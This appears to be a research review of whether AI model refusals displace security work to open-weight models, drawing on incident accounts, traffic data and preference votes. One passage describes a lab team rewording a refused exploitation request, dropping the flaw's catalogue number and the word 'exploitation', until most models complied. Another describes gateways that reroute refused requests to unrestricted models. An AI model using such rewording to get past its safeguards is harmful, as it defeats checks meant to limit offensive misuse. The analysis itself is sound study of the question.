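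The accounts also differ on how complete the refusal was. Lee writes that the models refused, while TechTarget says they "largely" did, which implies that some requests went through. Nobody has published the fraction. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis, both benign under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, so these blocks were probably errors. The log may explain them. According to Lee, it contained benchmark code that responders could not tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), and a filter would have had the same trouble.

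The responders moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure. This is unusually good evidence of displacement because Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and could have used GLM-5.2 from the start, but it sent the log to the commercial models first. It preferred those models and switched when they refused its requests. Without the refusal, it would presumably have continued with Claude.

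The result is harder to code. Hugging Face reports doing in hours what would usually take days, but that compares AI agents with manual work, not GLM-5.2 with Claude, so it can't show how much the refusal hindered the work. *The safety penalty*, an article by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, asserts that the switch delayed the response. It probably did, since setting up a second model takes time. But the record should include the time between the first refusal and the first useful output from GLM-5.2, and neither account gives this figure, which could be twenty minutes or a day.

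OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. A record of the case that stops in mid-July shows the move to open weights but misses the verified access, which should also appear if the record runs into August. The later entry doesn't reverse the earlier one, because access to OpenAI's models does not lift any block on Claude.

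Many people wrote about the incident because it was so striking. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) appeared on 27 July, the same day as Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes the investigation with GLM-5.2. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem, and the Hugging Face team reviewed it. Another SANS instructor, DeGrazia, drew a lesson from the case about local models for forensic work in *When Frontier Models Say No*. All these accounts trace back to the same responders and the same few days. A researcher who counts search hits for articles about refusals will therefore count Hugging Face a dozen times, though the accounts do help to fill in fields in the record of the case.

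### A code review that two companies' models refused

Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), a letter to readers, describes a less urgent task. Ng's team had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that produces documents, sends messages and updates calendars. The team wanted a security review of the agent's code, so it tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Fable 5, and then OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

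Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and Claude Code offered to continue on a less capable model. Codex started the review and, according to Ng, did a decent job of mapping possible lines of attack, but refused to go beyond a certain point. A coder should record a transfer for Claude and a partial refusal for Codex. An older model might have been able to finish the review, so the Claude entry should also note that the team declined the transfer.

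The team then used OpenWorker itself for the review, running it with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.2. Ng reports that this let the team complete the review and gain confidence in the system's security. Ng's letter does not include the number of flaws found or a comparison with what Fable 5 would have found. Because the team changed both the model and the harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), even a count of flaws would not show how good the models were.

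Claude may not refuse the same request now, since Fable 5.1 no longer blocks searches for flaws in source code. The Codex refusal may have depended on the prompt. Ng suggests a prompt that tells an agent to start a second agent and scan the whole codebase. If the team used a similar prompt, Codex may have refused because the task resembled the long autonomous research that OpenAI restricts.

### Users who stayed with hosted models

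Paul Giorgi, a vice president at ExtraHop, told TechTarget about a lab exercise in which a team asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a flaw in Windows' DNS software, which translates website names into network addresses. Many models refused when the request gave the flaw's catalogue number and asked about signs of active exploitation. The team then went back to the same models, described the investigation as a DNS server making connections it shouldn't, and laid it out as a step-by-step task. Most models completed that version, but one major model refused every version.

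This shows that rewording can work for a task, but not which change worked. The team removed the catalogue number, dropped the word "exploitation" and added structure, any of which might have been enough. Some models might also have answered the original request on a second attempt. The new wording might lead to a slightly different investigation, because a server can make odd connections for reasons unrelated to that flaw. For the destination field, most of the models count as retained. ExtraHop moved only the work it would have given to the model that kept refusing.

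OpenCode took another route, obtaining verified access after a hosted model refused to help during an attack. In October 2026, attackers broke into an older system behind its online platform, OpenCode Console, where some users keep API keys, the passwords programs use to reach AI services. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users (Bot Mutiny, *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users*, 2026), and developers reported unauthorised charges on their AI accounts. The keys could belong to customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Poireault, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

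OpenCode's customers use models from several providers, so the company almost certainly had alternatives. It chose verified access, which shows that a team under attack does not necessarily turn to open-weight models. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Whether OpenCode's experience counts against this depends on when the approval came, because access within an hour can help contain an attack, but access a week later can only help with the next one. The record should therefore include the times of the application and the approval, not just the provider's decision.

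Some users object to verified access. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer controls. Claude Code found a problem that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer objects to the application process because it takes several business days, asks for an identity document and requires users to give up exemptions from data retention. A company with secrets in its code might accept the wait but refuse to give up those exemptions. Confidentiality would then strongly affect where the company goes next, even though it had nothing to do with why the model refused.

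### The TechCrunch interviews and the question of permission

AI providers deliberately refuse some requests from offensive researchers, whose job is to find and exploit flaws. In July 2026, TechCrunch interviewed people at Crowdfense, RemoteThreat and the security consultancy NCC Group about these refusals. OODA Loop's summary of the TechCrunch article, *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, reports that limits meant for malicious hackers now also hinder offensive researchers and legitimate network defenders. French and Russian coverage followed within days. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that security researchers are leaving American models for open-source ones, some of them Chinese. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, adds that a model may refuse to analyse how an attacker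 could exploit a flaw even when the researcher has the product owner's permission.

These three articles probably draw on the same conversations, so they should not count as independent reports of researchers leaving. The statement "researchers are leaving" is also too general to code, because each record needs a firm, a task, a model and a date. One interviewee may supply several records or none.

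The three companies also do different kinds of work. Crowdfense deals in exploits, while a consultancy such as NCC Group tests systems for the clients who own them. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, a study for the British government's technology department (DSIT), similarly separates commercial red teams, which do legal and ethical testing, from tool developers and from groups that attack on behalf of third parties, usually without the target's consent.

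The permission entry determines which records count as displaced legitimate security work. A consultant testing a client's server has the owner's permission. Someone who develops an exploit for sale usually has no permission from the software's maker, even where the trade is lawful. If a refusal sends that person to an open-weight model, use has still moved, but it belongs in a separate column. A combined count would let critics of refusals present exploit dealers as defenders and let supporters dismiss consultants as exploit dealers.

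### Products that switch models automatically

In the cases so far, a person noticed a refusal and decided what to do. Security vendors are now building that decision into their products. TechTarget describes designs that send a request to another model when the first one declines it. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July 2026, has proposed a standard design for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The design keeps the centre's data and rules separate from the AI models, so that a vendor can replace a model that stops partway through a task.

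Cisco Talos describes a simple setup in which a gateway, a program between the analysts and the models, sends most work to a frontier model. The gateway checks the answers for refusals and passes any refused request to a smaller, unrestricted model that the organisation controls. The difficulty is getting both models to interpret a request the same way, since instructions written for one may not suit the other.

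Such a gateway would be a better source of records than any blog post. For every request, it could store the model it tried first, the refusal, the model that took over and whether the task finished. It would also record the dull failures that nobody writes about. But if it detected refusals by searching for set phrases, it would also reroute some requests that the first model had answered helpfully, and its log would show displacement that no safeguard caused.

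The unit of counting should also depend on what the study measures. Suppose a vendor with 200 customers installs a gateway that reroutes 10,000 requests in a month. All of those reroutings result from one decision by the vendor, and the analysts may never have noticed them. A study of what practitioners choose should therefore count the vendor once, while a study of where refused work ends up should count all 10,000 requests.

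A product's use of several models is not in itself evidence of refusals. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, found in tests described by TechTarget that no single model detected more than 40% of vulnerabilities and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Those results would justify running several models even if none of them ever refused. If a product gives every codebase to three models and one refuses, the customer loses that model's coverage, but no work moves to the other two because they were already given the same code.

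### Separating the refusal from other motives

People who move to an open-weight model often give more than one reason. Hugging Face called keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own machines a "second benefit". Begeek mentions flexibility and local operation among the attractions of open models. Price may be another reason. A researcher has to decide which of these reasons would have caused the move even without a refusal. Users' actions are a better guide to this than the order in which they list their reasons.

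To learn why a user switched models, it is most useful to check where they first sent the task. Hugging Face wouldn't have submitted the log to outside companies if confidentiality had been decisive. So the refusal caused the switch, and the privacy of a local model was an added benefit. That privacy could also lead Hugging Face to keep using GLM-5.2 for such work even if Anthropic fixed its filter. The record should therefore allow one motive for switching and another for staying.

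By contrast, a penetration tester whose contract forbids sending client data to any outside provider would use a local model whatever the hosted models allowed. The tester may still complain about refusals, perhaps from experience on other jobs, but refusals caused no displacement on this task.

It also helps to ask which other tasks the team moved. If a team moves only its refused tasks and keeps the rest on the frontier model, price is an unlikely explanation, because a cheaper model would be cheaper for ordinary work too. If the team moves everything at once, the refusal may have been the last of several reasons for leaving, or just a convenient one to mention. A gateway of the kind Cisco Talos describes makes it easy to see which tasks moved.

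Where the new model runs is another clue to why the user switched. Somebody who only wants to escape refusals can use an open-weight model through a hosting firm, so somebody who insists on their own machines probably also cares about controlling their data. This clue is weak for Hugging Face, which has plenty of its own infrastructure, and stronger for a small consultancy. Cisco Talos warns that shared computing clusters may reintroduce the guardrails and data-sharing concerns that the user was trying to escape, so an entry of "open-weight model" is incomplete without the host.

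Price can also discourage a move. Cisco Talos points out that buying the necessary processors can take months and that running them requires specialists most security teams don't employ. A team that wants to leave after a refusal but can't afford the hardware stays, and its record shows no displacement even though it is no more satisfied than a team that left.

### Who publishes and who stays quiet

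The cases above are ones that people chose to report. Teams are more likely to write about switching models and finishing the job after a refusal than about giving up, which is embarrassing, especially if an intruder was in their network at the time. Cisco Talos says every refusal sends the analyst back to doing the work by hand. That is too strong, since Hugging Face and Ng's team switched to other models, but manual work may well be the most common result, and hardly anyone would write a post about it.

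The effect on the figures is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the true share of refused tasks that go to open-weight models and $q$ their share among published cases. If those users are $k$ times as likely to publish as everyone else, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Two of the four coded cases ended on open-weight models, so the observed share $q$ is one half and the true share is $p = 1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is how many times as likely users who went to open weights are to publish as other users. The true share is about 9% if $k$ is 10 and about 67% if $k$ is 0.5. Users who went to open weights could be less likely to publish, because a company may be reluctant to admit that it ran a Chinese model on its clients' data. Nobody has measured $k$, and four cases would be too few to estimate the share even if $k$ were exactly 1.

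Commercial interest pushes $k$ upwards. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Four days after the disclosure, Boudier published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a guide to hosting an open model for cyber defence, on Hugging Face's site. Ng finished the review with an agent that the team had released shortly before, and urged readers in the letter to keep up political support for open-weight models. ExtraHop and Cisco sell security products, and both stand to gain when customers worry about depending on one AI provider.

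An interest in promoting open models doesn't make these accounts false. Ng's letter includes a picture of Fable 5's safeguards flagging the request, and Anthropic's published policy is to block such requests. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which a pure advertisement would be unlikely to include. The speakers' interest matters more for the result field. Speakers who promote open models have little need to exaggerate the refusal, because anyone can check it, but they have a strong reason to describe the replacement as a success, and outsiders usually can't verify that.

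Differences in practitioners' ability to switch models also distort the picture. Hugging Face could switch during an incident because it already had the machines and the expertise. In a comment under its disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be "enough" for organisations without that hardware, or whether they were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on a modest set-up. The reader who asked is closer to the typical defender than Hugging Face is, and may have no second model to report using.

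A survey of security staff could reach those people, provided that it asks the right question. Many would ask, "Have you ever switched to another model after a refusal?" Suppose a tester meets 50 refusals in a year and switches after each with a probability of 5%. Treating the refusals as independent, the chance of at least one switch is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The survey would report that 92% of testers had switched models after at least one refusal, even though 95% of refusals led to no switch. Asking about each tester's most recent refused task avoids this distortion. Respondents say what the task was, which model refused, what happened next and whether they would have used the second model anyway. These answers fill most of the record. The answer options have to include rewording the request, doing the work manually and giving up, or respondents who did those things will have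 no option that fits.

Recruiting the right respondents is also difficult. The researchers DSIT commissioned in December 2024 to study the offensive sector could not identify contacts from every part of it in the time they had. Their work began eighteen months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it is a poor baseline for reactions to the filters of 2026. An online poll about AI refusals would be quicker, but it would attract the people most annoyed by them, repeating the selection problem in a larger sample.

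### What a few good cases can settle

One well-documented case is enough to show that defenders sometimes switch to open-weight models after a refusal. Hugging Face's responders tried hosted models, met refusals and moved the same work to an open-weight model while the incident was still going on. Their case counts against any claim that legitimate defenders never switch, or switch only when they had planned to. Ng's team shows the same movement in routine work, with weaker evidence on motive. ExtraHop and OpenCode show that a refusal can also lead to a reworded request or verified access, so not every refusal should be counted as a user lost to open weights.

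These cases cannot be used to estimate how often practitioners switch to another model or return to manual work after a refusal. They do not include how many other responders were refused in the same month, how many of those had a second model ready, or how many went back to reading logs by hand. Even a hundred more accounts as good as Hugging Face's would not be enough to calculate a rate, because nobody has counted the total number of refusals.

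## Estimating switching from usage records and user choices

Practitioners' own accounts are too few to give a switching rate. Much larger datasets come from companies that route requests between models, which publish how much traffic each model receives, and from voting websites, which record which of two answers people prefer. Neither source links a refusal to what the same person did next, so researchers have to infer switching. Traffic data are most useful when a popular model suddenly disappears, as Fable 5 did in June 2026.

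### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. To comply, the company disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer and left its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Economists would call the suspension a natural experiment, an event not designed as a study that changes people's options for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Refused users tend to ask for riskier things than others, but the suspension avoids this problem because everyone lost the model on the same evening, whatever they had been asking it.

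*Quantitative Analysis*, an article about the suspension, uses daily figures from OpenRouter to work out which companies gained traffic. It measures traffic in prompt tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to count how much text users send.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
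| GLM, as published | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM, recalculated from daily figures | 1.8% | 1.3% | 7–8% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points that Anthropic lost between the second week and the fourth.

The published figure of zero for GLM is wrong. A daily table in the same article shows GLM-5.1, the previous version, handling about 63 billion tokens a day before the suspension, or nearly 2% of the first week's traffic. The weekly figures seem to count only GLM-5.2, since its daily totals nearly reproduce them. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from 1.3% to about 7%.

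Even the corrected shares don't give a diversion ratio, the fraction of a model's lost use that goes to one destination. GLM gained 5.9 points and Anthropic lost 3.1, which would make the ratio 190%. In tokens, GLM gained about 1.9 trillion a week and Anthropic lost 0.3 trillion, which would make it around 600%. A diversion ratio can't exceed 100%, so much of GLM's gain must have come from sources other than Anthropic's lost use.

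Anthropic's loss is also the wrong denominator. The order removed Fable 5, and a user who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 leaves Anthropic's total unchanged. Many users may have made that switch. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway between its customers' applications and AI models. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 within four days. A diversion ratio should divide by Fable 5's own lost use, and would probably show Opus 4.8 as one of the main destinations.

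The measured drop also depends on the starting week. The 20.7% comes from the week of Fable 5's launch, when many people were trying it out. Measured from the week before, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion.

The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones. GLM traffic fell to 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens on 13, 14 and 15 June, below the usual 63 billion, when Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. It should have risen if Fable 5's users had switched to GLM. The weekend could explain the first two figures, but 15 June was a Monday. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived, and to 600 billion the next day. Oddly, most of the initial surge went to the outdated GLM-5.1, perhaps because coding tools fell back to it automatically while the new model was overloaded.

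So the rise began with the launch of GLM-5.2. The suspension may still have added to it, because some of Fable 5's users might have found GLM-5.1 too weak and GLM-5.2 good enough. The traffic totals can't distinguish these users from those who would have tried GLM-5.2 anyway.

### What else changed that month

Fradkin states that any before-and-after comparison on OpenRouter depends on two assumptions: no other event of similar size occurs at the same time, and the event being studied does not itself bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away.

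The GLM-5.2 launch violates the first assumption. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* dates the launch to one day after the US restriction, while OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), the marketplace's page for the model, dates the API to 16 June. Both dates are within days of the suspension. Users also had other reasons to choose the model. According to Vercel, it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it led the open-weight models on a general index of ability, that it ranked second to Fable 5 on a web development leaderboard, and that nine hosting firms already offered it through OpenRouter.

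The second assumption probably fails too, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew by a third in three weeks. A developer who had used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own API and then tried GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter would add to GLM's OpenRouter traffic without reducing Anthropic's. This is one way the ratio can exceed 100%.

Open-weight models were already gaining before the suspension. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a tally of OpenRouter's ten largest labs, shows proprietary models falling from 60% of tokens in March to 40% in mid-June, or about 1.5 points a week. At that rate, they would have lost about three points in the two weeks after the suspension. In *Quantitative Analysis*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together lost 2.9 points. The match is partly luck because the two sources group the labs differently, but it leaves little of the loss to attribute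 to the suspension.

Vercel's gateway shows the same trend over a longer period.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Not yet released |
| May | At least 17% | Not yet released |
| June | 29% | Available for about four days |
| July | 36% | Available |
| August | 56% | Available |

The May figure is DeepSeek's share alone, which jumped from under 1% in a single month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The August figure comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). By October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the share above 70%. Growth of this size can happen without a suspension, since the largest jump by a single lab came before Fable 5 existed and the share kept climbing after Fable 5 returned.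 The rise from 11% to 29% is therefore not enough to show that the suspension caused much of it. The continued rise doesn't rule out an effect either, because some of June's switchers may have stayed away in July.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 was available, provides a rough comparison. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 eighth on the gateway by tokens at the end of July. GLM-5.2 had ranked eleventh over the last week of June, its second week on the gateway, and as high as seventh on single days. The two similar open-weight models did about equally well in their first two weeks, one during the suspension and one after it. Because this comparison has only one launch from each period and uses ranks rather than volumes, it can rule out a huge effect of the suspension but not a moderate one.

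Vercel calls Kimi K3's demand "new rather than diverted" because the older Kimi models lost little traffic. That only tests diversion within the Kimi family, so Kimi K3 may still have taken work from Claude or GPT.

Users were also switching because of price at the same time. Fortune (2026), citing data from the spending platform Ramp, reports that frontier models' share of use by American businesses fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, while Fable 5 remained on sale. Turnover is also high in general. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If that means a typical model loses half its traffic in six weeks, and it does so at a constant percentage rate, it loses about a fifth in any two weeks even without a refusal or suspension.

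### When Fable 5 came back

Any users the suspension drove away for good should have been missing in July. Vercel reports that Fable 5's daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before.

This figure describes July's teams, so it doesn't show whether the first customers left permanently. If 100 teams used Fable 5 in June and 1,000 in July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new even if all of the original 100 had come back. July would include more teams anyway, because its count covers a whole month and June's covers about four days. To show how many customers left, Vercel would have to report what share of the June teams returned.

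The returning product was different, too. It had the stricter filter, and *Quantitative Analysis* adds that it came with a weekly usage cap and a change to credit-based billing from 7 July. A team that stayed away might have objected to any of these. (The article dates the return to 3 July, while Anthropic and Vercel both give 1 July. A researcher should work from OpenRouter's daily counts and Vercel's reports, which come with definitions, and use articles based on them only as a guide. Vercel does have a commercial interest in customers who use many models.)

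### Why these figures say little about refusals

When a provider withdraws a model, users have to move all the work they did with it elsewhere, including ordinary coding. After a refusal, they can reword the request or keep using the model for everything else. Switching rates measured after a withdrawal might therefore overstate how many users would leave after a refusal.

For security staff, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Fable 5's filters had blocked most penetration testing and exploit development since launch, and Anthropic acknowledged during the suspension that many users found its safeguards too broad. Penetration testers who could hardly use Fable 5 for work lost little when it was suspended. Most of the movement in June therefore came from people with other jobs, many of whom had used the model for three days and could go back to what they had used the week before.

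Traffic totals can't isolate the security work either. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's own study, covers 100 trillion tokens, but the researchers had no access to the text of any prompt. An automatic classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts with broad subjects such as programming, role-play and translation. It would probably label a request to analyse malware as programming, the same as a request to change a web page's layout.

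If security work makes up 1% of all tokens and refusals push a tenth of it to open-weight models, the open-weight share would rise by 0.1 percentage points. That rise would go unnoticed among larger changes, such as the 4.4-point fall in DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter from the week of 2–8 June to the week after. Gateways also reroute traffic for technical reasons. In April, 3.5% of requests on Vercel's gateway succeeded only after the first route had failed because of an error, a rate limit or a timeout, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

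Tokens are also an awkward unit, because models use different numbers of them for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* reports about 42,000 tokens per task for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. If 100 tasks moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 would lose 1.6 million tokens and GLM-5.2 would gain 4.2 million, so the diversion ratio would appear to be 263% when it is actually 100%. Spending understates switching to open-weight models because they are so cheap. In June they handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received under 4% of the spending.

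Marketplace records may miss the most relevant destination, which is models that users run on their own machines. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 this way, the work didn't go through a marketplace. Vercel's open-weight share is even narrower because it counts only four labs that serve their own models. It excludes open-weight models such as Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS when other firms host them.

Databricks publishes a similar index based on traffic from thousands of enterprises. Its customers may resemble corporate security teams more closely than OpenRouter's do, but an index of total traffic still can't measure switching. To do that, a gateway would have to track individual accounts before and after a refusal.

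### Which models replace each other

Traffic data are better at showing which models people treat as substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found an obvious drop in the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but none in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. The release of Gemini 2.0 Flash caused no visible drop in the use of any comparable model, which suggests that it brought in new use.

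*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with a longer run of OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It found the same pattern for the Sonnet family, whose new models mostly take demand from older Sonnet models. It also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet stayed below 30% of tokens during 2025. Customers evidently saw differences that benchmarks missed, or had other reasons to pay more. The open-weight share has since grown far beyond its 2025 level, but customers may still prefer to stay within a model family.

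If that preference also holds when a model becomes unavailable, many users who lose Fable 5 will choose another Claude model before they consider GLM. But these studies only observed what users did when new models were released. Someone who moves from Claude 3.5 to a better Claude is upgrading, while a penetration tester refused by Fable 5 is looking for a model that will do the task, and Opus 4.8 may refuse it too.

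The number of users who already have a second model depends on how much use is required to count. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used one model for over 90% of their usage, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. In Vercel's April 2026 data, by contrast, teams sending 1,000 to 10,000 requests a month used three models on average, and those sending over 10 million used 35.

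These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Vercel counts a model as in regular use if a team sends it 100 requests in a month. A team with 10 million requests could send 100 to each of 34 models and still have more than 99.9% of its traffic on a thirty-fifth. Such concentration would make switching after refusals easier to detect, because a firm that normally sends 3% of its security work to an open-weight model has plenty of room for a visible increase.

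Consumers seem to divide their work in a similar way. In a representative survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Claude had only 7% overall but a third of coding tasks. If security staff choose assistants the way programmers do, a forecast of where they would go based on overall popularity would be badly wrong.

### Votes against refusals

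Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used nearly 50,000 of these comparisons to measure how people react to refusals.

Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the rest. The classifier separates ethical refusals, where a model declines because of its rules, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or the information. It also separates both from answers that include a disclaimer but attempt the task. The phrase search in the study of student defenders could easily count such answers as refusals.

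| Type of response | Wins against all responses | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time because many votes end in a tie. Both answers respond to the same prompt from the same person, so a refusal can't lose merely because riskier users received it. The comparison of ethical with technical refusals is weaker because the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts, and people may care more about the questions that trigger ethical refusals.

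Pasch also found that refusals did better when they were detailed and addressed the request, and when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content. But a 4% win rate does not mean that 96% of refused users would leave a product. Voters who asked for help see a helpful answer beside an unhelpful one, and can easily choose the helpful one without giving anything up.

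### Turning preferences into predicted choices

To predict where users would go if one model refused, economists often use a logit model. Each option $j$ has a value $v_j$, which combines everything that attracts or repels users on average, such as quality, price and the risk of refusal. The probability that a user chooses it is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

where the sum covers all the available options. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on the difference between their values. If Pasch's voters had never declared a tie, a 4% win rate would mean odds of 24 to 1 against the refusal, and a difference in value of $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$. If 28% of those votes were ties, the odds would be 17 to 1.

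Suppose users choose between four models in the proportions below, and the most popular one becomes unavailable for their task. The figures are invented.

| Option | Before | After, one kind of user | After, two kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | 50% | – | – |
| Same provider's older model | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Another company's closed model | 25% | 50% | 39% |
| Open-weight model | 10% | 20% | 16% |

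In the plain logit model, with one kind of user, every remaining share doubles, because the options left over had half the market between them. The open-weight model gains 10 points of the 50 that the refusing model lost, a diversion ratio of 20%. In general, when option $i$ disappears, the ratio for option $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{P_j}{1 - P_i} = \frac{0.10}{1 - 0.50} = 0.20$$

Anyone with market shares can calculate this formula, but it is unrealistic. It assumes that people who lose the refusing model choose among the other options in the same proportions as everyone else, which contradicts the finding that Sonnet users mostly move to other Sonnet models.

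The last column allows for two kinds of user. Half are loyal to the refusing model's provider. They choose the refusing model 80% of the time, the provider's older model 14%, the other closed model 4% and the open-weight model 2%. The other half choose the same four models 20%, 16%, 46% and 18% of the time. The combined starting shares are the same as before. When the refusing model disappears, most of the loyal users choose the provider's older model, and the diversion ratio to open weights falls from 20% to 12.5%. But if the refusals affected only the less loyal half, the ratio would be 22.5%. We can't tell from market shares alone which ratio is right, and people who do security work could easily belong to the less loyal group.

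The June suspension is a crude test of the plain formula. GLM had 1.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week before its launch. Even if Anthropic had lost its entire 20.7% share, the formula would have predicted a gain of only 0.3 points for GLM, which actually gained 5.9. The launch of GLM-5.2 raised GLM's own value, so a model fitted to the earlier shares would have missed nearly all of its growth, with or without a suspension.

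### Strict models and weaker competitors

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) built a discrete choice model from LMArena votes. It covers whether users want to send risky prompts and which AI model they expect to give the best response, given the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete for the risky prompts.

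For example, suppose voters prefer a closed model's answers to an open model's by 70% to 30% when both answer, and a refusal reduces the closed model's odds by a factor of 24, as in Pasch's data without ties. The open model then wins 91% of the votes when the closed model refuses. If the closed model refuses one risky prompt in five, the open model's share of votes on all risky prompts rises from 30% to 42%, even though its answers haven't improved. If the closed model refuses one in three, the two models split the votes about evenly.

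Kireyev and Vitorino also used their model to examine what would happen if every AI model had to follow the same moderation policy. Market concentration could increase in favour of proprietary models, because open models would lose their advantage on risky prompts. The effect of one provider's refusals therefore depends on what its competitors refuse, since refused users have fewer places to go if all providers tighten their policies together.

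The study supports the claim that refusals can move demand towards weaker open models. It doesn't measure how much of that demand comes from security professionals, and its "risky" category includes many prompts unrelated to security. The market shares are predicted from votes, and several features of the arena make votes a poor guide to what a company would buy.

A voter sees both answers at once, for free, and without knowing which company made them. A penetration tester who wants a second answer has to find another model, pay for it or install it, and check whether the client's contract allows it. Some employers forbid Chinese models however good their answers are. These obstacles would keep many people with a refusing model even if they would always vote against it. Each of Pasch's comparisons also contains a single prompt and response, so nobody could reword a refused request. Rewording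 may be the most common way to stay with the same model.

Voters also rarely have to act on the answer. Most can judge only whether it looks helpful, whereas a tester who runs a faulty exploit will find out within minutes that it doesn't work. An incident responder might prefer a refusal to a confident but wrong account of what the intruder did, which could leave the intruder inside the network. In this respect, arena results probably make a weak model that complies look more attractive to professionals than it is.

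Pasch's votes may also understate how much refusals annoy security testers. Voters were more forgiving when a prompt was clearly sensitive, perhaps because many agreed that the model should decline. A request to break into a server looks sensitive to almost anyone, but a tester with a signed contract knows the work is legitimate and has no reason to think the refusal was fair.

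## Designing a study that measures displacement directly

No published study appears to have tracked what security professionals do after a model refuses them and compared them with similar people whose requests the model fulfilled. Researchers have solved parts of the problem for Facebook comments, general chat logs and street crime, and their methods suggest five designs. The main obstacle is finding someone who can see both the refusal and where the user goes next.

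| Who holds the records | The refusal | Arrival at another company's model | Use of local models | Permission for the work | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Most |
| Commercial gateway | Yes | If both models run through it | No | No | Many |
| Employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few |

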